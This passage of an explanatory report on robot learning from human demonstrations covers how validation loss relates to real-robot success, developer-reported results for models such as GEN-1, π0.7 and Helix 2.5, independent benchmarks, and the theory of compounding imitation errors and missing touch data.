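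*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) is a small-scale test of that question, using a low-cost arm that had to pick up a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations and compared their validation errors with their success rates over a total of 930 attempts on the arm. Within each kind of policy, those with lower validation error tended to succeed more often, but the number of demonstrations predicted success just as well. Among policies of the same kind that had trained on the same demonstrations and differed only in their random starting point, validation error did not predict which would do better.

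Validation error was misleading when comparing different kinds of policy. A diffusion policy had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. In 96% of its attempts, the arm never left its resting position. The demonstrations began with a short idle period, and the policy had apparently learned to stay idle. Validation error could not reveal this, because the person eventually moves in every held-out recording. Training on recordings without the idle start raised success from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70, although validation error was slightly higher.

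Part of the reversal is an artefact, because Cowling measured the error over a shorter stretch of movement for the diffusion policy than for the others. π0.5 and SmolVLA can be compared fairly because their errors were measured over the same length of movement. After 200 demonstrations, their errors were nearly the same, yet π0.5 succeeded in 73% of attempts and SmolVLA in 38%. Almost all of that difference came from attempts in which SmolVLA's arm never started moving. Once the arm moved, the two did about equally well, so the error does contain some information about skill, but a robot needs more than the ability to predict the next movement in a successful demonstration.

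This was one easy task on one cheap arm, and large models may behave differently, but Lin and colleagues saw similar reversals in their own experiments. In one case, they compared updating all of a pretrained vision network during training with making only a small adjustment to it. The small adjustment gave a lower validation error (0.0049 compared with 0.006) but also a lower score on the robot (0.72 compared with 0.90). They now use validation error mainly to spot policies with obvious faults.

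The way researchers calculate the error can also hide a fault in the policy. Zheng et al. and Bi et al. both sample several action chunks from the policy and compare their average with what the person did. When demonstrators differ over which sleeve to fold first, a policy that always reaches between the sleeves gets about the same error as one that picks a sleeve each time, because the second policy's samples also average to a point between the sleeves.

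Generalist AI tries to catch such cases with a second measure, reverse KL divergence, which is meant to show whether a policy commits to one of several reasonable actions. The two measures can rank datasets differently. Of the eight pretraining datasets the company compared, one that combined two styles of collection had the highest validation error on two of three groups of tasks but the lowest reverse KL divergence on two of three. Generalist AI concludes from its large-scale comparisons that quality and diversity matter more than volume. This agrees with the robot tests by Lin and colleagues, but the published comparison of the eight datasets includes no success rates, and the datasets' validation errors differ by less than 5%.

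If a developer adds data without changing the model or training method, a falling validation error is a reasonable sign of progress. Validation error is a poor basis for choosing between models or data suppliers, and none of these studies gives a formula for converting it into a success rate.

### Past the measured range

A curve that fits well inside the measured range can still be wrong outside it. The XR-2 experiment offers a small test. A power law through its failure rates at 30 and 120 hours would have predicted 88% success at 160 hours, and a log-linear law 94%. The actual figure was 82%. The six-point gap could be chance, but the twelve-point gap is harder to explain that way.

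The choice of formula matters more the further the curve is extrapolated. A power law drawn through the values of EgoScale's log-linear law at 1,000 and 20,000 hours stays within about 3% of that law everywhere in between. At 200,000 hours, the log-linear law gives an error of 0.0081 and the power law 0.0105. At 2 million hours, the power law's error is six times as high as the log-linear law's. The log-linear law reaches zero error at about 3 million hours, which is impossible if people sometimes act differently in the same situation, because no policy could then predict every action exactly. Zheng and colleagues do not extrapolate their law. The task completion score also cannot keep rising by the same amount with each tenfold increase in hours, because it would pass its maximum of 1 before 200,000 hours.

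A more realistic formula adds a floor, $E = E_\infty + A\,D^{-\alpha}$, where $E_\infty$ is the error that remains however much data a developer collects. Lin and colleagues left it out because they had only six points for each curve. Their formula gives 1,191 training places for a score of 0.99 on the mouse task, 37 times as many as they used, and they have not tested this forecast. The same calculation for pouring gives about 3,200. If the gripper dropped the bottle often enough to lower the score by 0.02, no number of training places would raise it to 0.99.

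Even a correct formula holds only while new data is as varied as the old. The 20,854 hours in *EgoScale* cover 9,869 scenes, or about two hours per scene. For the formula to hold at 200,000 hours, a collector would probably need about 100,000 scenes. Recording the same shops and kitchens for ten times as long would add hours but not variety, and in experiments by Lin and colleagues, this kind of repetition soon stopped helping.

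## What robots trained on demonstrations can do now

Robots now succeed at a few simple tasks about 99% of the time after training on roughly an hour of data from the robot itself. A humanoid tested in September 2026 succeeded in 56% of its attempts at household chores in homes it had never entered. Much of the gap reflects how long each task was and how much of it was new to the robot. Both results come from companies testing their own robots.

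### Two hundred boxes in a row

GEN-1, the successor to GEN-0, produced the 99% figure. Generalist AI's *GEN-1* (2026) reports that the company pretrained the model on over half a million hours of recordings from people wearing low-cost devices, and on no robot data. The company then used about an hour of robot data for each task, so the model had to learn the task and the robot's body at the same time.

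| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% shows what pretraining contributed, because both columns describe versions of GEN-0. The rise from 64% to 99% has several causes. GEN-1 had nearly twice as much pretraining data and more computation. Generalist AI also changed its post-training methods, added several forms of human guidance, changed how the model runs on the robot, and used reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a policy improves from the scored results of its own attempts. The company did not publish a test that separates the effects of these changes, so the 99% is not evidence that copying people is enough. GEN-1 can also work faster than its demonstrators, which Generalist AI attributes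 partly to learning from experience.

Generalist AI does not state how many attempts its percentages are based on, but it filmed long runs without human intervention. The robots folded 86 T-shirts, packed over 100 phones, folded over 200 boxes, serviced over 200 vacuums and packed blocks over 1,800 times. A robot with a true success rate of 99% would complete 200 attempts without a failure only about 13% of the time ($0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$). The box-folding robot is therefore better than 99%, or it was lucky, or the company picked its best run. The block run is much stronger evidence of a success rate above 99%, because a 99% robot would complete such a run about once in 70 million tries. The T-shirt run is weaker evidence, because even a robot with a 97% success rate would fold 86 in a row about 7% of the time.

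### One failure every 20 minutes

A success rate of 99% sounds close to perfect, but a fast robot soon reaches its hundredth attempt. If each attempt takes $t$ seconds and succeeds with probability $p$, the average time between failures is

$$T = \frac{t}{1-p}.$$

GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, so $T$ is about 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes. The table compares GEN-1 with GEN-0, with a hypothetical robot ten times as reliable, and with a napkin-folding robot from Dyna Robotics.

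| Robot and task | Success rate | Time per attempt | Time between failures | Failures in 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-0, box | 81% | 34 seconds | 3 minutes | 161 |
| GEN-1, box | 99% | 12 seconds | 20 minutes | 24 |
| Hypothetical, box | 99.9% | 12 seconds | 3 hours 20 minutes | 2.4 |
| DYNA-1, napkin | 99.4% | 102 seconds | 4 hours 40 minutes | 1.7 |

The box times cover only the folding, from the first touch to the finished box. Counting the time spent fetching the cardboard and putting the box away would make the time between failures slightly longer.

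How serious a failure is also depends on what happens next. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, report that DYNA-1 folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention. Its five or so failures left some napkins badly folded but did not stop the robot. A crushed box that blocks the next one is more serious. If a person needs a minute to clear each blockage, one attendant could in theory look after 20 GEN-1 robots, but fewer in practice because some failures would happen at the same time.

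Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots that pick and move items exceed 99% reliability and may reach 99.9%. GEN-1 would have to eliminate nine in ten of its remaining failures to reach 99.9%. Generalist AI acknowledges that some jobs need higher success rates or speeds than GEN-1 offers, and that GEN-1 fell short of 99% on some of the tasks the company tried.

Other companies are putting such models to work, although they publish fewer numbers. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets outside developers train the company's latest models on their own data. One partner's wheel loader fills a dump truck on a commercial site in Utah with no operator inside. Another partner, the robot maker Almond, spent four days using the service to get its two-armed robot to smooth the rough edges of spacers. Physical Intelligence found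 that every application needed the same cycle of collecting demonstrations, training, testing, and using the failures to decide what to record next. A general model shortens this cycle, but developers still have to go through it for each task to get dependable work.

### Learning from a single example

GEN-1.5, the successor to GEN-1, needs far less data to attempt a new task. A person records a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds with a pair of handheld grippers, and the company places the recording in the model's input. The input has room for 30 seconds of video and other sensor readings, and the rest of it holds what the robot is currently sensing. The robot then attempts the task with objects in new positions, without further training.

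This method produced GEN-1.5's 59% average across ten tasks, including opening a jar and taking money out of a wallet. The model reached 83% after ten training steps, using about 50 demonstrations of each task. In another test, it reached 66.5% on one task after a single training step on one minute of data. Generalist AI reports that earlier robot models could need tens of thousands of steps.

According to *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026), the example video shows the robot which task to do now, and the robot does it with abilities it already has. A few seconds of video cannot teach it how to grip, twist and recover from a slip. Ten training steps changed GEN-1.5's weights by less than 0.15%, which supports this reading. Li also quotes Ted Xiao, a researcher who worked on Google DeepMind's robot models, who called learning from one demonstration a "holy grail" of robotics and GEN-1.5 the best result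 so far toward it.

Generalist AI did not train GEN-1.5 to learn from examples and is not sure why it can. The ability may come from the repetition in physical work. A recording of someone packing ten parcels gives a model nine chances to predict how the next parcel will be packed from how the previous ones were, and practice at such predictions may also make it better at continuing from an unfamiliar example.

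The robot could combine examples. Given one recording of someone unzipping a pouch and another of someone taking money out of it, the robot did both in sequence and produced the connecting movements, which neither recording showed. In some cases, a person could demonstrate with bare hands in front of the robot's cameras.

The example can also come from a simulator. A scripted program, an RL policy or a person controls a simulated robot as it performs the task, and the recording goes into GEN-1.5's input. The real robot then does the task, even though its hands and the objects' sizes and positions differ from those in the simulation. The model's pretraining included no simulated data. Engineers usually transfer skills from simulation by training a policy there on the task itself, which takes many attempts, but GEN-1.5 needed only one simulated attempt to specify the task. Generalist AI says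 this works for a subset of tasks and gives no success rate.

Skills that GEN-1.5 learns from an example are more brittle than those it learns through further training. They are also short, and their 59% success rate is far too low for production. They may be most useful as a quick start before a developer records more demonstrations.

The same model sometimes does things that nobody demonstrated. After five minutes of demonstrations of sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, it swept with a banana when no brush was available. Given a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. When a sheet of paper covered the bowl, it removed the paper first. But a model trained only to put one block into a bowl sometimes began sorting blocks by colour. A factory might value the first three behaviours but would probably not want the last, and all four seem to come from the same breadth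 of experience. Generalist AI had already warned, in discussing GEN-1, that improvised movements have physical consequences.

### Unfamiliar kitchens and an unfamiliar robot

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 dates from April 2026 and was still the newest model on the company's list of releases in October. The company tested it without any task-specific training in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data (Ai et al.). The model was given 14 sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying items away or wiping up a spill, and followed a much larger share of the instructions than π0.5 and π0.6 did. It also handled indirect requests better, such as picking up whatever one would use to eat soup.

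In the harder test, π0.7 had to fold a T-shirt with a pair of UR5e industrial arms. Most of its folding data came from a smaller, lighter robot, and none came from the UR5e arms. Operators of the small robot often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the UR5e, π0.7 instead gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms better, so it was doing more than replaying the movements in its data.

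For comparison, Ai and colleagues recruited ten of their most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of teleoperation. None had folded a shirt with the UR5e arms, and each made three attempts without practice. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time, and π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time. The operators scored slightly higher on a measure that gives credit for partial folds, 90.9% against 85.6%.

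With only 30 attempts, a result near 80% would be unsurprising if the operators' true success rate were anywhere between the low 60s and about 90%, so the test cannot show that person and policy are equal. No whole number of successes in 30 attempts gives 80.6%, so the figure must come from some other way of counting or averaging. The comparison also covers only first attempts. An operator would probably improve over an afternoon, while π0.7 would need more training to do so. Still, the result matters for data collection, because a company could record folding on a cheap, light robot and use the skill on a heavy one like the UR5e, which is hard to steer precisely.

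Across their experiments, Ai and colleagues report success rates of over 90% for many familiar tasks and 60 to 80% for new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. For a two-minute task, a drop in the success rate from 95% to 70% would shorten the average time between failures from 40 minutes to under 7 minutes.

### Thirty rented homes

In September 2026, the humanoid maker Figure ran one of the largest tests of robots in unfamiliar homes. It rented 30 houses in the San Francisco Bay Area, where robots running the Helix 2.5 model tried to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. They succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%) in a blind evaluation, according to the Chinese news report *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (爱范儿, 2026).

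Figure counted an attempt at tidying a room as a success only if the robot collected all 13 to 15 toys and no person had to intervene for safety, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. Under such a rule, long tasks have lower success rates than short ones even if the robot is equally reliable at each step. If a robot handles each of 14 toys correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others, it clears the room with probability $q^{14}$, so a 56% success rate requires a $q$ of only about 0.96.

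A model pretrained on Index, Figure's collection of video from paid contributors, succeeded in 56% of attempts, compared with 9% for a model without that pretraining. Both models had the same design and the same task-specific data. The gain from human video is less dramatic per toy, but still large. If both overall rates applied to tidying, the chance of handling each toy correctly, $q$, would rise from 0.84 to 0.96, so the share of mishandled toys would fall from about 16% to 4%.

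The 9% model started from random weights, while most developers would start from a vision-language model, as Figure did for the previous version, Helix 02. The test therefore shows that Index helps a great deal compared with no pretraining, but not how it compares with starting from a vision-language model. Helix 02 allows a rough comparison. It needed data from the place where it would work, while Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate in homes that were not in its training data, using half as much task-specific data.

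The robots were fairly slow. In Figure's footage, one took about a minute and a half to tidy a room but more than five minutes to fold four towels (智东西, *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law*, 2026). Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, released four hours of video from the homes, which gives outsiders more to judge than the usual short clips. Someone would need to check on a robot that leaves nearly half the beds unmade. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, sees progress in adapting to new surroundings but a substantial gap before household work is dependable.

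Another company, Dyna Robotics (2026), pretrained its DYNA-2 model on over a million hours of egocentric human video, nearly 50 times the amount in *EgoScale*.

### How new is a new task?

Developers differ widely in what they call new. Figure describes its test as "zero-shot", meaning done without specific training, but its robots had already trained on all three chores in other places, and only the homes and objects were new.

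| Result | What was new | What the model had already trained on |
|---|---|---|
| GEN-1, 99% | Nothing, after an hour of robot data | The task on that robot |
| π0.7 folding shirts, 80% | The pairing of task and robot | Folding on a smaller robot, and other tasks on the UR5e |
| GEN-1.5 from one example, 59% | The task, as far as Generalist AI knows | A vast range of human activity |
| Helix 2.5, 56% | The homes and objects | The same chores elsewhere, and human video |

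Even a careful developer may not know what a large dataset contains, because a useful movement can appear under a different label or as part of another task. For example, a video described only as cleaning a garage may show someone tipping a dustpan into a bin. Generalist AI searched the descriptions of 1,891,392 scenes to check whether GEN-1.5's training data showed a dustpan being used to lift blocks. It found nothing closely similar, but the search could have missed movements that the descriptions left out. π0.7's training data may also have included movements useful for its air fryer task, since similar appliances appeared in its human data and in third-party datasets.

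Percentages can also mislead, because a model could have trained on a great deal of towel folding even if that task made up a tiny share of its data. According to the Chinese report on Helix 2.5, no single task in the test made up more than 1.90% of the pretraining data. But Figure's *Introducing Index* puts uploads at 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day, and 1.90% of one day's uploads would be about 820 hours.

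Ai and colleagues argue that the distinction matters little in practice, because if a robot can do an unplanned task by recombining familiar pieces, its owner need not collect data for that task. This is right for the owner, but the distinction still matters for predicting what the robot will do next, because success on a task close to the data is weak evidence of success on a task far from it. Researchers could measure how much related recordings contribute by removing them all and retraining the model, but that is expensive and requires finding the recordings first.

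### Tests by outsiders

None of the success rates for GEN-1, GEN-1.5, π0.7 or Helix 2.5 come from independent testers. Developers choose the tasks, the objects and when to publish, and even honest choices can favour their own models. Independent tests mostly cover models that anyone can download.

The best known is *RoboArena* (2025). Laboratories at seven universities tested seven general policies on the DROID robot arm, making 612 comparisons between pairs of policies. The two policies in a pair have to start from the same conditions, but the next pair can face a different task in a different laboratory, so the tests can cover many more scenes. Most benchmarks instead fix the task and try to recreate the same scene everywhere, which is difficult with real objects. A program combines RoboArena's comparisons into a ranking. By July 2026, the project had recorded 3,883 sessions and 10,783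 episodes, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026).

RoboArena's ranking uses Elo scores, which also rank chess players. In the usual form of the system, policy A, with score $R_A$, should beat policy B, with score $R_B$, with probability

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

A policy that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of comparisons between them. Both could still fail most of the tasks, because the score measures only which policy did better.

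The method also depends on volunteers completing all the evaluations assigned to them, and *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams often did not. If an evaluator abandons comparisons that are going badly for one policy, that policy's score rises. RoboArena now marks entries with few comparisons, including one that was competing for first place at the time.

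NVIDIA's RoboLab, a benchmark in simulation, measures absolute success rates. On one set of 420 attempts, π0 succeeded in 6.4%, NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6 in 10.0%, and π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that outputs its actions differently, in 23.3%. These policies ranked 20th, 19th and 18th, so they are not the best available. Simulated images may also put policies trained on real video at a disadvantage, though NVIDIA reports that RoboLab ranks policies in much the same order as RoboArena does with real robots. Jangir et al. (2026) combine the two approaches in *RobotArena ∞*. They build simulated copies of real scenes, ask people which of two policies did better, and then change textures and move objects to see whether the policies still work.

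Rivière and Denain reviewed the public evidence task by task in February 2026, without running their own tests. They judged that folding laundry and tidying a bedroom worked reasonably well in controlled settings, while cooking a simple meal and assembling furniture remained at an early research stage. Robots typically took three to ten times as long as people. Success averaged about 52% on Physical Intelligence's "Robot Olympics", a set of difficult tasks that included turning a key in a lock, with under nine hours of data for most tasks.

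Rivière and Denain's main complaint was that developers rarely showed a skill working with new objects or in new places. The tests of π0.7 and Helix 2.5 have since supplied some of that evidence for household chores, but much is still missing, as cooking shows. They think a robot cook should be able to learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations. GEN-1.5 can learn to open a jar from one demonstration, but a recipe combines many such steps, and some mistakes, such as burning a sauce, can't be undone.

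## What copying people leaves out

A cook who never burns a sauce never shows a robot how to rescue one. Demonstrations have several gaps like this, and more recordings of the same sort narrow only some of them.

| What demonstrations lack | Do more of the same recordings help? | What else can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Practice at correcting small drift | Yes, a lot at first | Noise during recording, or corrections where the policy strays |
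| Rescues from larger mistakes | A little | Recordings of the robot's own failures and the way out of them |
| Skill beyond the demonstrator's | No | Scored attempts by the robot |
| Touch and force | No | Recordings from touch and force sensors |
| The true cause of an action | Only if they break old habits | Similar scenes with different instructions |
| The demonstrator's reasons | Partly, if the policy has a longer memory | Annotations |
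| The results of other actions | No | Failed attempts with the outcome marked |

### How one slip can spoil a thousand steps

After a mistake, a robot may face situations unlike any in its training data. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated how much this can worsen performance.

Write $T$ for the number of steps in a task, and $\varepsilon$ for the probability that the policy picks a wrong action in a situation the demonstrator would have reached. In the worst case, the first wrong action takes the robot somewhere unfamiliar, and every later action is wrong too. A first mistake at step $t$ then spoils $T-t+1$ steps. The probability of a first mistake at any given step is at most $\varepsilon$, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

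$$\varepsilon T + \varepsilon(T-1) + \dots + \varepsilon = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le \varepsilon T^2.$$

Suppose a robot performs a task of 1,000 steps, which takes 20 seconds at 50 commands a second, with an error rate of 0.1% per step. If every mistake stayed isolated, it would make one wrong move on average. In the worst case, where every step after the first mistake is also wrong, it has a 63% chance of making a mistake and averages about 368 wrong steps. An error rate of 0.01% reduces that average to about 48, but doubling the task to 2,000 steps at the lower rate raises it to 187, nearly four times as many.

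Small errors usually matter less in real tasks than in this calculation. If a gripper is two millimetres off its usual path, the policy still receives a familiar image and will probably act sensibly. But the calculation helps explain why a policy that looks almost perfect on recordings can fail on a robot.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). Engineers train a policy on demonstrations and let it run. The demonstrator then supplies the right action for each situation the policy reached, and the engineers add these situations and actions to the dataset, retrain the policy and repeat. The policy gradually learns what to do in the situations its own mistakes lead to.

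Suppose that the final policy has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ in the situations it creates itself. Suppose also that a single mistake costs at most $u$ steps if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. The proof compares a run in which the policy does everything with one in which the demonstrator does the last step, then the last two, and so on back to the start. Each of these $T$ changes replaces the policy's choice at one step. The two choices differ with probability $\varepsilon$ on average, and a difference costs at most $u$, so the total cost is at most

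$$u\,\varepsilon\,T.$$

If the demonstrator can undo any mistake within five steps, the robot in the example loses about five steps instead of 368. If a mistake is permanent, as with the burnt sauce, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than the one for plain copying. The guarantee also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, and few engineers would run a thousand rounds on a real robot. People also find it awkward to name the right action when they aren't steering the robot, so practical versions let them take over.

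### Whether length has to hurt

The $T^2$ result assumes a given error rate. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that longer demonstrations also provide more evidence about where a policy is wrong. Training can use that evidence if it maximises the log probability of the recorded actions, as behaviour cloning usually does. The probability that a policy gives to a whole demonstration is the product of its probabilities for each step, so a very low probability for one recorded action greatly reduces the product.

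Let $J$ be the expected score on a task, with the total score between 0 and $R$. If training chooses among $|\Pi|$ possible policies using $n$ demonstrations, then, up to a constant factor,

$$J(\text{demonstrator}) - J(\text{policy}) \lesssim \frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

The length of the task, $T$, does not appear in the bound. If the robot earns points at every step, $R$ grows with $T$, but the loss grows only in proportion to $T$, not $T^2$. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, methods like DAgger cannot improve on this bound. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the performance gap between the policy and the demonstrator did not widen as tasks got longer.

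The proof assumes that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and that some available policy copies the demonstrator exactly. These assumptions are reasonable for chess moves or words, but a joint angle can take any value in a range, so a learned policy will nearly always be off by some fraction of a degree. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) explains that the guarantee then fails, because its measure of error counts even a tiny deviation as a full error.

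Their own result is much more pessimistic. They construct control problems that look harmless, in which the demonstrator is smooth and consistent and the effect of any nudge dies away quickly. They consider smooth policies that choose one action at a time from the current state, with at most a fixed amount of random noise. Whatever method is used to train such a policy from the demonstrations alone, on the hardest of these problems its error when run is at least $e^{cT}$ times the error achievable on the demonstrations. Here $T$ is the number of steps and $c$ is a positive constant. As an illustration of exponential growth, a deviation that grows by 1% at each step is about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 steps, which turns a tenth of a millimetre into about two metres.

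The proof uses two systems, each with its own demonstrator, and too little data to tell which system the learner is controlling. Corrections that steady one system make the other unstable. Sending no commands would keep both steady but would not copy the demonstrator. In a simulation of such a system, random commands and no commands both ended up with smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

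These are worst cases, and errors don't grow exponentially for every robot with continuous actions. The walking robot in the experiments by Foster and colleagues was one exception. Common engineering practices also help. In the simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, a diffusion policy drifted less than plain regression, and executing actions in chunks of four or eight reduced the drift further. They also prove that simple behaviour cloning is enough if the demonstrations cover a wide range of the possible situations.

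If the system is unstable, like a pole balanced on a palm, no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in errors in the worst case. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proposes adding random noise to the commands while the demonstrator works. The noise pushes the robot off its path, and the recording shows how the demonstrator brings it back. On simulated running robots, this worked about as well as more elaborate methods like DAgger, without running a half-trained policy.

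How much drift matters seems to depend on the amount of training data. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, trained policies in simulation to pick up a table leg and screw it into a table top. Their demonstrator was a program that acted only on what the policy could also observe. Policies trained on 100 demonstrations did best when they executed four actions between observations, a sign that accumulating errors were hurting them. With 200 or more demonstrations, policies did best with a new observation after every action. Zeng and colleagues therefore consider drift a secondary problem once a dataset reaches a moderate size. The theoretical paper on chunking found that drift mattered more on a tool-hanging task, which Zeng and colleagues suspect reflects a small training set.

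### Few mistakes to recover from

Careful demonstrations contain few fumbles, so skilful demonstrators make the recovery problem worse.

Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, try to teach policies to recover from errors using existing recordings. During training, they shift the recorded joint readings by a small random amount, as if the arm had strayed, and require only the later part of the predicted chunk of actions to match the recording. The policy can use the earlier part to choose how to return to the recorded movement. Ordinary noise training requires a match from the first step, which mainly teaches the policy to ignore the shift. The method improved average success across 51 simulated tasks, with flow, transformer and diffusion policies.

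Using a program to alter the recordings is an inexpensive way to teach an arm to return to its path after a small deviation, but the program leaves the rest of the scene as the camera recorded it. The arm cannot learn what to do about a cup that has tipped over, because none of the altered recordings shows one.

Broad collections of demonstrations do contain some mishaps, such as tipped cups. That may partly explain why GEN-1 could regrasp a washer that someone had knocked out of place, a situation Generalist AI describes as well outside its training data. But robots fail in ways that people seldom do, such as closing a hand on empty air after misjudging a distance by two centimetres, or trying to lift a box with one finger caught under the flap. Engineers have to run a policy to find the situations in which it fails, as with the clothes-folding policy XR-2.

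### The demonstrator's ceiling

At best, all the guarantees above ensure only that the robot performs as well as its demonstrator. If an operator takes a minute to fold a shirt, a robot that copies the operator perfectly will also take a minute.

Teleoperation lowers this ceiling because operators work well below their own ability. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026), a survey of robot hands, describes two devices that can be compared directly with teleoperation. People wearing DEXOP, an exoskeleton that mechanically drives a robot hand, worked 2.4 to 8 times as fast as teleoperators, depending on the task. Collecting data with DexWild, which uses a glove and cameras, was 4.6 times as fast as teleoperation.

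A developer could try to play the learned movements back faster, but Generalist AI notes that friction behaves differently at higher speeds, images blur, and the robot has less time to react. A sleeve that slides smoothly over the table when pulled slowly may flick up when pulled fast. The company credits part of GEN-1's speed to pretraining on people's own quick movements, which taught the model about fast motion before it controlled a robot.

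A policy trained on demonstrations can perform better than the average demonstrator. Speed and quality labels can steer π0.7 towards the best episodes in its data, and it may combine one operator's quick grasp with another's neat fold. But labels can only bring a policy closer to the best work in the dataset.

To outperform the people it copies, a robot has to try variations and find out which ones work better. Rudin's criticism of teleoperation is most convincing on this point, since more recordings of people struggling with a controller can only teach a robot to copy their struggling more accurately. His claim that every moved shelf and new door handle requires a new demonstration is much less convincing, because the policies that Lin and colleagues trained in 32 places worked fairly well in new places.

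### What fingertips feel

*Physical AI (2026)*, a survey of robot learning, gives how firmly to grip a wet cup as an example of something easier to demonstrate than to specify. But a demonstration conveys this only if the recording includes force measurements, which most video lacks.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks the lack of touch data will make the current approach to humanoids fail. His 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* begins with the fields where learning from large datasets has worked best: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. In each, engineers first put the data into a form that preserves what matters to people. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands using techniques from telephone engineers, who had worked out how far a voice could be compressed and still be understood. Engineers have no comparable form for touch,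 and nobody can record a touch, send it to another person and play it back.

Human hands depend on touch. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of a hand, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. He also describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she drops matches, struggles to turn them the right way and takes four times as long.

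Brooks concludes that companies filming people's hands are collecting the wrong data, and that no amount of it will produce dexterity. He also thinks they are wrong to train policies that turn current sensor readings directly into movement, because people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he predicted that deployable dexterity would "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". Brooks ran a humanoid research group at MIT and now builds wheeled warehouse robots, so he competes for investors with the companies he criticises.

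The match films support his argument less than he suggests. The woman lit the match with numb fingertips, which shows that sight and experience can make up for much of the missing touch, although the task takes longer. But the films do not show that a robot could learn the skill from video, because she could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, and she had learned it with full sensation.

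Results from robots also count against the strongest form of Brooks's claim. After pretraining on egocentric video, the robot hands in *EgoScale* could sort cards and use a syringe, though far from reliably. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's guess that robots trained on demonstrations are precise to between one and three centimetres, which is enough for handling towels. But in 2023 ALOHA was already slotting batteries into a remote control, which takes much finer placement.

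There is good support for a weaker claim, that touch helps a great deal when contact matters. Pei's survey covers several systems that record touch. For RealDexUMI, people wore the same hand that the robot would later use, with touch sensors in its fingertips. The resulting policies succeeded in 88.75% of attempts across eight tasks. Without touch they succeeded in 70%, so the failure rate nearly tripled. TouchScale, released in October 2026, contains 500 hours of data from gloves with 880 sensing points per hand, synchronised with video. Adding a training stage on this data raised success on four contact tasks from 22.5% to 57.5%. That stage also added new video, so touch may not explain the whole gain.

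Brooks's point that touch data lacks a common form has held up best. A policy can often use images from an unfamiliar camera, but touch sensors differ in where they sit, what they measure and how strongly they respond. Training on TouchScale raised a model's overlap score for predicting contact on an unfamiliar sensor from 0.13 to 0.38, where 1 would be perfect. Pei considers this far from good enough for direct reuse and recommends putting the same sensor on the person and the robot. Another system, TactAlign, learns to translate between readings from a human glove and a robot hand. A robot could then screw in a light bulb using touch data from people, while average success fell to 28% without the translation.

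Touch data is also scarce. TouchScale has about a thousandth as many hours as GEN-1's pretraining data. Collectors can close that gap only by recording with new hardware, because ordinary video doesn't record touch. *The Curse of Precision* likewise showed that a wrist camera allowed a level of precision that extra demonstrations could not reach.

Letting operators feel what the robot touches is a separate improvement, with weaker evidence. In an early study with grippers, feedback made data collection 6% faster and raised the success of the trained policies by about 11%. With a robot hand, vibration on the operators' fingers raised success by 2 to 16 percentage points across six tasks, but only nine people took part. Pei found no large study linking multi-finger feedback to better policies.

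Some newer systems already divide the work roughly as Brooks proposes. A large model plans the movement, and a faster controller beneath it adjusts to contact. His prediction for 2036 may still be right, but the obstacle he identified now looks like a shortage of suitable data and sensors, which companies have begun to address.

### Copying the wrong cause

A policy learns which actions go with which observations but not why, so it can rely on observations that did not cause the demonstrator's actions. Researchers call this error causal confusion.

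The table-clearing recordings behind π0.7's predecessors, in which rubbish always went in the bin, are a good example. The instruction $c$ added nothing to the observation $o$:

$$\pi(a \mid o, c) = \pi(a \mid o).$$

Nothing in training therefore favoured a policy that followed the instruction over one that ignored it.

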